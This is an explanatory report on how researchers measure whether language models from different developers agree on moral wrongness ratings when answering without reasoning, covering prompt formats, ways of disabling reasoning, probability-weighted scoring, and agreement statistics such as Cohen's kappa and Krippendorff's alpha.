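# Do language models from different developers agree on moral wrongness when they answer without reasoning?

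## What does it mean for a model to judge wrongness without reasoning?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Users sometimes ask them moral questions. Since about 2020, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have asked them such questions systematically, to find out what judgements the models make and whether models from competing companies make the same ones.

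In *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models*, Fourie, Ray and Manicom (2026) named an act, such as breaking a promise, and asked for the model's "immediate sense" of how wrong it is, from 0 (does not seem wrong at all) to 100 (seems deeply wrong). The message said that they did not want a worked-out ethical analysis and ended with "Reply with the number only." A model might answer 70. The acts came from the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten rules of common morality, which forbid killing, causing pain, deceiving, cheating, breaking the law and so on. In the experiment, a short conversation about the user's profession came before the question, but the question also works on its own.

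### How the number comes about

A language model writes in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, single characters or numbers. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model computes, from the text it has received, the probability that each token in its fixed vocabulary comes next. A sampling procedure picks one token, the program adds it to the text, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text. The same process produces both paragraphs and bare numerical answers such as "70".

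Suppose that after the question about promises the probabilities are 0.6 for "70", 0.3 for "80" and 0.1 for "50". If asked many times, the model will answer 70 about six times in ten, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how closely the sampling follows the probabilities. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so the answer should always be 70. Researchers who can see the probabilities can also skip the sampling and compute the weighted average, 0.6 × 70 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.1 × 50 = 71. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) did something close to this for models whose developers disclose the probabilities, and averaged ten answers for the rest.

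A chain of thought is text in which a model works through a question before giving its answer. It can change the answer because each new token depends on all the text before it. If the model first writes that many promises are trivial and that people often have good excuses for breaking them, those sentences become part of the input from which it computes the number, which may then be 40 instead of 70. With reasoning off, the model gives its judgement without first producing a chain of thought, visible or hidden. *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) uses separate prompts for answering with and without reasoning. "Label Only" asks for the moral label straight away, while "Reasoning-Then-Label" asks for free text and then the label.

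An explanation that follows the answer differs from a chain of thought, although the two can look alike. Kirgis asked for a code from 0 to 4 and allowed a comment on the next line. The number is already fixed when the model writes the comment, so the comment can't change it. But the number can influence the comment, because the model is now continuing a text that includes it, and a likely continuation of "3: Very wrong" is a sentence in favour of 3. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) therefore analyses chains of thought and after-the-fact explanations separately. The comment is also not a dependable report of how the model arrived at the number. *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) points out that models have no special insight into their own workings.

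"Without reasoning" means that the model doesn't write out any reasoning before it answers. It still does a large calculation to produce its first token, and developers' settings for turning off reasoning differ in how much else they turn off.

### Rating, verdict and choice

Studies of moral judgement in language models use different tasks. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers and finds answer formats that include right-or-wrong verdicts, graded scales, multiple choice and free text. Three tasks are most relevant to this report.

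A wrongness rating is a number on a stated scale. Fourie and colleagues used a scale of 0 to 100. Kirgis used a scale of 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong") for one-sentence scenes, such as a girl laughing at another student who forgets her lines in a school play.

In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) asked models for a binary verdict on an act, permissible or not. The answer format put the verdict before the explanation, so that with reasoning off the explanation could not influence the verdict.

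In a choice between actions, the model picks the one it would take. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (2024), a post from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a survey that counted how often a model picked each option when asked repeatedly. Wasson and colleagues used a format between a rating and a choice. They showed the model two situations and asked which was morally worse, and the model replied "1" or "2". This reply ranks the two wrongs without committing the model to doing either.

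A model can answer the three tasks differently without contradicting itself. Suppose a model rates the wrongness of killing an innocent worker at 95 out of 100, then receives a case from Madur's set in which a runaway trolley is heading for five workers and a lever would divert it to a side track where one worker stands. The model may well choose to pull the lever, killing an innocent worker. The rating places an act on a scale, while the choice compares it with the alternative, which here is five deaths. One explanation that Madur reprints describes pulling the lever as choosing "the lesser of two tragic outcomes". The model could also call pulling the lever permissible and still rate its wrongness at 40, because people disagree about whether a justified lesser evil is still somewhat wrong, and a prompt seldom settles the question.

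People's moral judgments also differ from their choices. In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, Tassy, Oullier and colleagues (2013) asked students two questions about each of a set of dilemmas, "Is it acceptable to…?" and "Would you…?". Some participants said they would do things they had just called unacceptable. *Moral Dilemmas in Hospitals* cites an experiment whose participants were more willing to sacrifice one brother for five brothers than one stranger for five strangers, though they rated the two acts equally wrong. So if one model's ratings differ from another model's choices, the difference may come from the task.

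### Four kinds of consistency

A model's moral judgements can be consistent in at least four senses. Repeatability means that the model gives the same judgement when asked the identical question again. Consistency across wordings means that it gives the same judgement when asked the same question in different words. The other two senses compare models. A model family is the set of one developer's models that share a name and lineage, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, and a version is one released model within a family. Cross-family agreement is the degree to which models from different families judge the same scenarios alike, and researchers measure it with several statistics. Consistency across versions is the degree to which a newer model judges as its predecessor did.

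Take these invented ratings, from 0 to 100, for a single act in two wordings:

| Model | First wording, three askings | Second wording, three askings |
|---|---|---|
| Family A, older version | 70, 70, 70 | 40, 40, 40 |
| Family A, newer version | 85, 85, 85 | 85, 85, 85 |
| Family B | 55, 70, 85 | 60, 70, 80 |

The older version of A gives the same rating each time it sees the same wording, but its rating drops thirty points when the wording changes. The newer version's rating stays the same across repeats and wordings, but it differs from the older version's by fifteen points on the first wording and forty-five on the second. B's ratings vary widely between repeats, but they average 70 on both wordings. A researcher who used only the first wording and compared only averages would find that B and the older A agree exactly, even though they are thirty points apart on the second wording.

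A model can give the same answer every time even when it barely favors that answer over the alternative. If it gives "permissible" a probability of 0.51 and "impermissible" 0.49, it should answer "permissible" every time at a temperature of zero, but a slight rewording of the question could change the answer.

A model may also change its answer after a rewording without changing its moral judgement. Huang (2026) notes in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* that "no" in a yes-or-no question is at once the logical verdict, a particular word and the option printed last. A model that favours the last option will say "no" more often for reasons unrelated to the act.

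Good designs test separately whether a model gives the same answer when a question is repeated and when it is reworded. Madur asked every question three times and, as a separate test, presented ten scenarios in two wordings each. The FAR.AI survey likewise measured how reliably a model picked an option under one fixed wording, and then how consistent its answers were when the wording changed. But only 28 of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed assessed consistency across similar scenarios or repeated queries.

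### Why researchers ask for quick answers

Judgements made without reasoning matter partly for practical reasons. A chain of thought takes time and money, so an operator whose software handles many short requests has good reason to do without it. Fourie and colleagues chose to study small non-reasoning models, which they describe as widely deployed. Snoswell and colleagues say that models already deal with ethical questions, for example in healthcare chatbots that advise on treatment and in systems that help moderate online content. When such a system answers without reasoning, its immediate judgement is the one that affects people.

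A quick answer also shows the model's default judgement, the one it gives before any written deliberation. Researchers need this baseline to tell what deliberation changes. Madur's study is based on comparing the same model's answers to the same scenario in an "instant" mode and a "thinking" mode, so differences between models cannot explain a change in verdict.

Turning reasoning off also makes it easier to measure how strongly a model leans toward an answer. When the whole answer is one token, a single query is enough to get its probability. Wasson and colleagues ran all their models with reasoning off because they could not extract the probabilities after a deliberation. They had to leave out Claude because its developer, Anthropic, does not disclose the probabilities, and they concede that treating a first-token probability as a preference is an assumption.

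Snoswell and colleagues doubt that verdicts are the right thing to measure. In most tests, the model gets a scenario in which someone has already picked out the morally relevant facts, whereas an adviser at work has to notice them among many other details. They also distinguish understanding moral concepts from acting on that understanding. On this view, a rating of 70 for breaking a promise is at most evidence of understanding, and it would be rash to infer from it how an AI agent will behave when a promise becomes inconvenient. That seems right, and it limits what quick ratings can be used for, but they can still be useful for comparing models if all the models face the same question.

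### The comparison with human intuition

A quick answer followed by an explanation is also how people usually make moral judgements, according to *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001). The dominant view in psychology at the time was that people reach these judgements by reasoning. The paper opens with a story about a brother and sister, both at college, who have sex once, in secret, with contraception and without harm to either. Most people who hear the story immediately say that it was wrong and only then look for reasons. They mention inbreeding and then remember the contraception, or they mention emotional harm, which the story rules out. Many end by saying that they know it is wrong but cannot explain why.

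In Haidt's account, a fast intuition causes the moral judgement, and slow reasoning follows when somebody demands a justification. The person then reasons like a lawyer building a case rather than a judge looking for the truth. Haidt thought that reasoning only rarely produces the judgement itself. He offered the theory as a plausible alternative rather than established fact, and it describes how people judge without claiming that they should judge that way. Its critics include Fine, who disputes the small role it gives to reasoning in *Is the Emotional Dog Wagging Its Rational Tail, or Chasing It?*

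A model that prints "3" and then defends the 3 resembles the people in Haidt's theory, who judge first and justify afterwards, and Kirgis takes Haidt's work as a starting point. But the resemblance is mostly in the order of events. Haidt's intuitions include moral emotions, such as a flash of revulsion, and nobody has shown that models have such emotions. Almeida and colleagues use words like "intuition" for models while remaining neutral on whether models have mental states. If models have none, the words refer to something that functions similarly but is fundamentally different. The lawyer comparison also fails. People defend their judgements to others, whose intuitions they hope to shift, and this social exchange is half of Haidt's theory. A model that answers a single isolated question has nobody to persuade. Its explanation fits its answer because the answer is already in the text when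 it writes the explanation.

When someone condemns the siblings at once, Haidt can at least suppose that the verdict expresses a moral reaction. For models, Wasson and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is producing a morally appropriate output, from moral competence, which requires that the output respond to the moral content of the question. When a model answers with only a number, the answer is evidence of performance at most.

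After a model has learned to predict text, its developer shapes how it answers through further training, called post-training, which often uses human preferences. A default judgement may therefore reflect the company's decisions as well as the text the model learned from. That text includes a great deal of moral philosophy. Madur warns that the trolley cases and other classics are almost certainly in the training data of every model tested, so a model may simply reproduce the answer philosophers settled on. A one-token "permissible" for the lever case could then repeat a conclusion that other people had reached through long published argument.

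## How is reasoning switched off, and what computation remains?

Researchers can get a judgement without a chain of thought by choosing a model that was never trained to reason at length, turning off the reasoning setting of one that was, or instructing the model to reply with only the answer. Some reasoning can still occur with each method, so studies often combine them.

### Three ways to get an immediate answer

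A reasoning model is trained to write a chain of thought before its reply, usually in a separate part of the output that users see only as a summary or not at all. Fourie and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, which lacks this training and so has no hidden stage before its reply. It can still reason in the reply itself. In their experiment, which also included a Google model, 44 of 12,000 replies were hedged answers in prose, although the message asked for only a number. Fourie and colleagues recovered ratings from 36 of these, and some of those ratings may have followed a sentence or two of argument. The 36 are a tiny share of the 11,934 ratings they analysed, but longer or harder scenarios might produce more such replies.

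This method also restricts the choice of models. GPT-4.1 mini dates from April 2025, so a researcher who compares it with a newer reasoning model can't tell whether a difference comes from the reasoning or from other changes between the models.

Using a setting to turn off reasoning avoids that problem. The researcher sends the question through the developer's programming interface with a parameter that controls reasoning, so the same model can answer with reasoning on or off. When reasoning is fully off, the model produces no hidden chain of thought before its reply. However, some developers' lowest setting only reduces reasoning, and under any setting a model can still reason in the visible reply before giving a number.

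An instruction to give only the answer controls only the visible reply. Kirgis asked every model to respond only with a code from 0 to 4 and left the parameters at the developers' defaults. A model without reasoning training then gives the number before any other text. But the sample also included two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which can write a long hidden chain of thought and still obey the instruction by replying "3". Their ratings were therefore probably produced with reasoning, even though they look the same as the others.

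Reading a model's replies won't show whether it reasoned. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for programmers, many recent Claude models by default return their thinking as an empty field, though Anthropic still bills the customer for it. The number of billed reasoning tokens is a better check. With reasoning on, Madur reports averages ranging from 33 tokens per question for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 2,639 for Qwen3.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Model families are easier to compare with reasoning off because, where the setting works, they all use zero reasoning tokens.

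### Settings in the 2026 studies

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) reports its settings in detail, as do the studies by Madur and by Fourie and colleagues. It asked 12 models about patients whose own habits, such as smoking or heavy drinking, may have contributed to their illness. The models rated how responsible the patient was and chose who should receive a scarce treatment. Seven of them answered both with and without reasoning.

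| Model | Study | How the study turned reasoning off | Is it fully off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Madur | Left out the thinking parameter | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Hosseini and colleagues | Left out the thinking parameter | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | Madur; Hosseini and colleagues | Reasoning effort "none" | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Hosseini and colleagues | Reasoning effort "none" | Yes |
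| GPT-4.1 mini | Fourie and colleagues | No setting needed | Yes, a non-reasoning model |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Madur | Thinking level "minimal" | Not guaranteed |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Hosseini and colleagues | Left at its default, "minimal" | Not guaranteed |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Fourie and colleagues | Thinking budget of 0 tokens | Yes, as the study describes it |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3.5 | Madur | Reasoning disabled through the host, Together AI | Yes, as the study describes it |
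| DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hosseini and colleagues | Thinking disabled through DeepSeek's own interface | Yes, as the study describes it |
| Llama 3.3, Llama 4 Scout, GPT-OSS-120B | Hosseini and colleagues | Left at the default of the host, Groq | Depends on the model |

The Gemini 3 entries are the weakest in the table. According to Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide*, "minimal" is equivalent to no thinking for most queries, but Google doesn't guarantee that thinking is off. The guide mentions complex coding as the exception, so a short moral question probably gets an immediate answer. Madur describes the Gemini comparison as one between minimal and low thinking, and tested Flash because the larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, doesn't accept "minimal". Hosseini and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro only with reasoning on.

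It is also unclear whether GPT-OSS-120B answered without reasoning. Hosseini and colleagues class it as non-thinking because Groq gave them no way to control its reasoning, but it may have reasoned anyway. A count of its reasoning tokens would show whether it did.

### Which newer models still allow it?

Researchers can no longer turn reasoning off in several recent models. The table is based on Anthropic's documentation page, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* and Google's pages for the Gemini 3 and 3.5 models. "Effort" is a separate setting for how much work the model puts into a reply.

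| Developer | Can be turned off | Can be reduced, with no guarantee that it is off | Cannot be turned off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5; Claude Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5 (up to "high" effort); Claude Sonnet 5.5 (up to "high" effort, for questions without tools) | – | Claude Opus 5.5; Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2; Claude Mythos Preview, 5, 5.1 and 5.2 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | – | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol |
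| Google | – | Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 does not support the ordinary "disabled" value but does support "between_tools", which turns off thinking before the reply and leaves only short progress updates between uses of tools such as a search engine. A moral question needs no tools, so the reply contains only text. Google gives Gemini 3.5 Flash the same "minimal" level and warning as Gemini 3 Flash. The entry for Gemini 3 Pro comes from *Gemini が考えています*, a Japanese page of Google's documentation.

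With reasoning off, researchers can compare only some versions of some model families. A series of Claude Opus models has to end at Opus 5, because Opus 5.5 rejects the setting. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol accepts "none" as a reasoning setting, but its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, doesn't. Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, a reference page for programmers who use OpenAI's models, lists GPT-5.1 as the first to support "none", so an OpenAI series can't start with an earlier reasoning model. A comparison that includes GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI calls its most intelligent model, has to use at least "low" reasoning.

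Defaults have also changed, which can spoil a replication. Madur turned Claude's reasoning off by leaving out a parameter, as did Hosseini and colleagues. This works for the Claude models they tested, but from Claude 5 onwards, leaving out the parameter turns reasoning on. A researcher who repeated only the reasoning-off runs of either experiment, changing only the model's name, would therefore turn reasoning on without getting an error message about thinking, and the thinking field would be empty by default.

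Newer Claude models use "adaptive" thinking, in which the model decides whether and how long to think about each question, and may skip thinking when a request is simple. A study that left this setting on might therefore get immediate answers to easy moral questions and reasoned answers to hard ones. If models agreed less on the hard questions, researchers couldn't tell whether the difficulty or the reasoning was responsible, so the study could be worse than one with reasoning on throughout.

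### Why the order of fields matters

Many studies have the model answer in JSON, a format that gives each piece of the answer a labelled field. A program can then collect thousands of answers without anyone reading them. But the model writes the fields in order, so earlier fields can influence later ones.

Madur asked for six fields in this order: a verdict in words, a binary judgement, a confidence rating from 1 to 5, an ethical framework, two or three sentences of reasoning, and the principle applied. The framework was a label such as "utilitarian", which judges acts by their consequences, or "deontological", which judges them by duties and rights. The verdict came first, so neither the label nor the reasoning could affect it.

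If a researcher moved the reasoning field above the verdict and changed nothing else, the model would write its reasons first. Asked whether someone may push a stranger off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, it might write that pushing would use the stranger as a means. It would then compute its verdict from text that includes this objection, which would make "not permissible" more likely. The reasoning setting would still be "off", but the reasoning field would work as a chain of thought two or three sentences long. Readers of such a study therefore need to check the answer format as well as the setting.

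A model may also write the fields in a different order from the one requested. Software that reads JSON usually looks fields up by name, so it would accept the answer regardless of their order. Researchers can check the order if they keep the raw text of the replies.

Ratings can influence each other in the same way. Hosseini and colleagues asked in a single message whether a patient was responsible for smoking, for the organ failure and for missing out on the transplant. A model that has answered "definitely yes" to the first two questions computes its third answer from text that includes those answers. To check for this effect, they reran all the models with each question on its own. Average ratings shifted by 0.44 points on the five-point scale, though they judged their main conclusions unchanged.

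### From replies to a rating

With reasoning off, researchers still have to decide how to turn a model's output into one rating. Suppose a model using Kirgis's scale from 0 to 4 gives a probability of 0.60 to "4", 0.25 to "3", 0.10 to "2" and the remaining 0.05 to other tokens.

Researchers can take a single reply, which takes little compute but may be unrepresentative. If a model gives "4" a probability of 60%, then at a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, four replies in ten will be something else.

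They can also combine several replies. Madur collected three per question and took the majority verdict, while Kirgis averaged ten for most models. Hosseini and colleagues ran ten sessions per condition, and Fourie and colleagues ran thirty. The random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of replies, so in the example it is typically about 0.39 points with three replies, 0.21 with ten and 0.12 with thirty.

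Repeating the question helps only if the replies can vary. At a temperature of zero, the average of any number of replies should be 4.00. At a temperature of 1, it will be close to 3.53, almost half a point lower for the same model and question. Ratings from two studies, or from two model families within one study, are therefore comparable only if they use the same temperature, and the developers make this difficult. Madur used zero for Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen but the default for Claude and GPT, because Anthropic doesn't allow zero with the thinking setting used and OpenAI's interface has a non-zero default. Google recommends leaving Gemini 3 models at 1.0. Temperature matters less for a majority vote on a two-way verdict, since the more probable verdict usually wins anyway.

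Where the developer discloses the probabilities, researchers can calculate the expected rating directly. Developers report them as logarithms, so Kirgis's formula first converts them back:

score = s₁ · exp(ℓ₁) + s₂ · exp(ℓ₂) + s₃ · exp(ℓ₃)

Here s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the three most probable ratings and ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ₃ are the logarithms of their probabilities. In the example, the score is 4 × 0.60 + 3 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.10 = 3.35. The three probabilities add up to only 0.95, and dividing the score by this sum gives 3.53.

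The correct value depends on which tokens have the missing 0.05 of probability. If it belongs to the rating "0", the correct value is 3.35, because a zero adds nothing to the sum. If it belongs to "1", the correct value is 3.40. If it belongs to tokens that aren't ratings, such as the opening word of a refusal, then 3.53 is the average of the ratings the model would give.

Kirgis didn't divide by the sum, which can distort comparisons between models. Imagine a second model with probabilities of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.10 on the same ratings, and the rest on tokens that aren't ratings. Its score is 2.80 without the division and 3.50 with it. The two models rate the act almost the same, but without the division their scores differ by more than half a point. Kirgis could use the formula only for xAI's models and OpenAI's non-reasoning models. The other models' scores are averages of their replies,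 which aren't lowered in this way, so the formula may make OpenAI's and xAI's models look slightly more lenient than the others. The effect is negligible when a model puts nearly all its probability on two or three ratings.

How well the method works also depends on the scale. With five one-digit codes, the top three tokens usually cover most of the probability, but a scale from 0 to 100 has 101 possible ratings, and the top three may leave out much of it. Hosseini and colleagues used phrases instead of numbers, including "definitely no" and "definitely yes". These begin with the same word, so the probability of the first token can't distinguish the two ends of the scale.

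OpenAI tells programmers not to request probabilities unless the reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't support that setting, so a probability-weighted score can't be computed for them. Anthropic doesn't disclose probabilities either. Of the more precise methods, only averaging repeated replies therefore works across all the large families.

### What happens before the first token

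A model with reasoning off still does a great deal of computation before it writes "70". It passes every token of the question through a stack of layers, often dozens. Each layer updates what the model has computed about that token, using information from the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for each possible next token.

A model might be asked how wrong it was for Anna to sell Ben a bicycle and later take it back without asking. To treat this as theft, the model has to infer that the sale made the bicycle Ben's, and that Anna therefore took something she no longer owned. An earlier layer can compute something that corresponds to "the bicycle is Ben's", and a later layer can use it, without the model having to write out either step.

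A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps can build on one another before it produces the first token. A chain of thought extends this limit because each intermediate result the model writes passes through all the layers again. Anthropic describes a model that answers in a single pass as having "no scratch work, no checking, no changing approach halfway through", which it says hurts performance on, for example, proofs, tricky bugs and long projects. It gives no figure for how much a model can do in one pass.

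The moral studies offer some indirect evidence about what models compute without written reasoning. In one experiment, Hosseini and colleagues varied what two patients had known about the health risks of a habit. Models without reasoning gave the kidney to the patient without the habit in 30.6% of cases when both patients had known the risk, and in 10.3% when neither had known nor had easy access to the information. The models gave their choice in the first field of the answer, so they had written nothing about the case before choosing. Some of them ran at Gemini's "minimal" level or at a host's default, so a little hidden reasoning may have contributed.

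In one of Madur's examples, DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning disabled called stealing food from a supermarket permissible for an unemployed parent whose children had not eaten for two days, and for a working-class parent whose pay was late. It called the theft impermissible for a middle-class professional who simply didn't pay. An immediate verdict can evidently depend on the circumstances as well as on the word "steal". Turning reasoning on changed the verdict in only 1 to 9% of Madur's scenarios, depending on the family, so the computation before the first token was usually enough to reach the same verdict as reasoning.

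None of this shows how the model reaches its verdict. It could reach the same one by inferring that hungry children make the theft necessary and that necessity excuses it, or by having learned from many similar texts that hungry children and "permissible" go together. To measure how many steps a model can take internally, researchers need to ask it, with reasoning off, questions that have known answers and a known number of steps, such as sums of increasing length. Moral scenarios don't suit this test because they rarely have an agreed answer or an agreed number of steps.

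Rating a one-sentence act such as breaking a promise presumably takes few steps, so an immediate answer may be nearly as good as a reasoned one. A long case where wrongness depends on who knew what, and when, is more likely to need more computation than the model's layers can do in one pass. If two models disagree about such a case with reasoning off, one of them may simply have gotten the facts wrong.

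## How is agreement between models calculated?

Once every model has judged every scenario, researchers can measure agreement by checking whether the models put the acts in the same order, give them the same numbers, or reach the same verdicts. Which of these matters depends on the use. A moderation team that reads the worst posts first only needs the order to be right, but if software deletes every post rated 60 or more, each rating has to fall on the correct side of 60.

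In this invented example, two models rate five acts from 0 to 100, and a rating of 60 or more counts as the verdict "wrong":

| Act | Model A | Model B | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning a neighbour's dog | 90 | 100 | Both "wrong" |
| Stealing a colleague's wallet | 70 | 80 | Both "wrong" |
| Breaking a promise to help a friend move house | 50 | 60 | Only B "wrong" |
| Lying about liking a present | 30 | 40 | Both "not wrong" |
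| Reading a stranger's messages over their shoulder | 10 | 20 | Both "not wrong" |

### Same order, different numbers

Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order of the acts. It runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, and here it is 1. Pearson's linear correlation, r, measures how closely the two sets of ratings follow a straight line:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²]

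Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two models' ratings of act i, ā and b̄ are their average ratings, and Σ means a sum over all acts. A's average is 50 and B's is 60, so both models' ratings differ from their averages by 40, 20, 0, −20 and −40. The top and bottom of the fraction are both 4,000, so r is 1. Subtracting the averages removes B's extra ten points.

A difference in scale doesn't affect the correlation either. If a third model rated the acts 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10, its correlation with A would also be 1. *Ten quick tips for getting the most scientific value* gives the example of temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, which have a perfect linear relationship although the numbers differ. Rank and linear correlations can differ. A model that rated the acts 99, 98, 97, 96 and 10 would have a rank correlation of 1 with A but a linear correlation of 0.73.

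Researchers can use the mean absolute difference to check whether the numbers match. This is the average gap between the two models' ratings, regardless of which is higher. In the example it is 10 points. The average of B's rating minus A's is also 10, which shows that B is consistently harsher. If B had been harsher on some acts and more lenient on others, this second average would have been closer to zero.

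Another statistic, the intraclass correlation, has versions for consistency and for absolute agreement. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, warn that a reported value is impossible to understand unless the researcher says which version it is. For A and B, the consistency version gives 1 and the absolute agreement version gives 0.95.

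### Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of acts on which the verdicts match, here four out of five, or 80%. But two models that handed out verdicts at random would also match sometimes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the raw agreement, which is 0.80 here. Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance if each model kept its own rate of "wrong" verdicts but its verdicts were unrelated to the other model's. A calls 40% of the acts wrong and B calls 60% wrong. By chance, both would say "wrong" with a probability of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and both would say "not wrong" with a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so Pₑ is 0.48. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48), or about 0.62. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

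The result depends on the cut-off. If 65 or more counted as "wrong", the same ratings would give agreement on all five acts and a kappa of 1. Researchers who convert ratings into verdicts should therefore try several cut-offs.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Kappa compares two models at a time, so five model families produce ten kappas. Krippendorff's alpha gives a single value for any number of models, and it works for ratings as well as verdicts. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, defines it through disagreement:

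α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ = (1 / n) · Σ o(c,k) · δ²(c,k)

Dₑ = (1 / (n(n − 1))) · Σ n(c) · n(k) · δ²(c,k)

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Σ is a sum over all ordered pairs of values, c and k, that a model can give. The total number of judgements is n, of which n(c) have the value c and n(k) have the value k. o(c,k) counts how often one model gave c and another gave k to the same act. Each pair of judgements counts in both orders, and if m models judged the act, each ordered pair counts as 1/(m − 1), so the act adds m to the total of o(c,k). δ²(c,k) is the size of the disagreement between c and k, which for verdicts is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't, and for ratings is (c − k)².

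The example has ten verdicts, five "wrong" and five "not wrong". One act has mismatched verdicts, and the mismatch counts once in each order, so Dₒ is 2/10 = 0.20. Dₑ is (5 × 5 + 5 × 5) / 90 = 0.56, and alpha is 0.64. The ratings of each act differ by ten points, so Dₒ for the ratings is 10² = 100. Dₑ is 1,833 because the ten ratings are spread from 10 to 100. Alpha is 0.95 because the ten-point gaps are small compared with the differences between acts.

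Alpha and kappa also differ in how they calculate the agreement expected by chance. Kappa uses each model's own rate of "wrong" verdicts, whereas alpha pools the verdicts of all the models. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) objects that kappa can therefore be higher when two raters differ systematically. Suppose two models agree on 60 of 100 acts and each calls 60 acts wrong. Kappa and alpha are then both 0.17. If the models still agree on 60 acts, but one calls 60 wrong and the other only 30, kappa rises to 0.26 and alpha to 0.20.

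Alpha can also be calculated when some judgements are missing, which helps if a model refuses to answer. In simulations from *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (Zapf, Castell and colleagues, 2016), alpha stayed accurate even with half the judgements missing. However, the researchers deleted judgements at random, and a model may refuse mostly on the most disturbing scenarios, so the result may not hold for refusals.

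### Sets full of plainly wrong acts

Suppose two models judge 100 acts. Both call 90 of them wrong, and each model alone calls 5 others wrong, so there is no act that both accept. Raw agreement is 90%. But each model says "wrong" 95 times, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, use the same figures to illustrate how high raw agreement can go with a low kappa. The problem comes from the mix of acts:

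| Both "wrong" | Only A "wrong" | Only B "wrong" | Both "not wrong" | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| 85 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |
| 90 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 |

The last two rows differ by only five acts, yet their kappas differ by almost half a point. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani et al., 2017) reports a similar pattern in real data. Three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials, nearly all of which had randomly assigned individual patients, rather than whole communities, to treatments. The evaluators' observed agreement on whether a trial had done this was 84%, but kappa was 0.04.

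Raw agreement of 90% is not evidence that the models respond to differences between the acts. A program that always prints "wrong" would match model A on 95 of the 100 acts, more than model B does. The kappa of −0.05 reflects this, but it doesn't show that the models have different standards either, because a set with hardly any acceptable acts can't test whether two models accept the same ones.

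Zec and colleagues recommend another statistic, Gwet's AC1, which calculates chance agreement differently and gives 0.89 for the last row. This seems a poor remedy for comparing models, because AC1 would be 0.95 between A and the program that always prints "wrong". Reporting agreement separately for each verdict, a solution that Shankar and Bangdiwala attribute to Cicchetti and Feinstein, is more informative. The two models give 190 "wrong" verdicts in total, 180 of which match the other model's verdict, and 10 "not wrong" verdicts, none of which match.

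A scenario set made up of murder, torture and fraud will therefore produce high raw agreement between almost any two models, and a kappa that depends on a handful of acts. Kappas from sets with different mixes of acts aren't comparable, and Geijer and colleagues warn against comparing them across studies. The customary labels don't help much, because the five-act example would count as "substantial" agreement, the label for a kappa above 0.6.

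### Ceiling effects

Ratings have a related problem at the top of the scale, called a ceiling effect. If A rates an act 95 and B is generally ten points harsher, B can only answer 100, so the gap shrinks to five points. If both models give 100 to killing one person and to killing a thousand, their ratings match perfectly but don't show whether either model considers the second worse.

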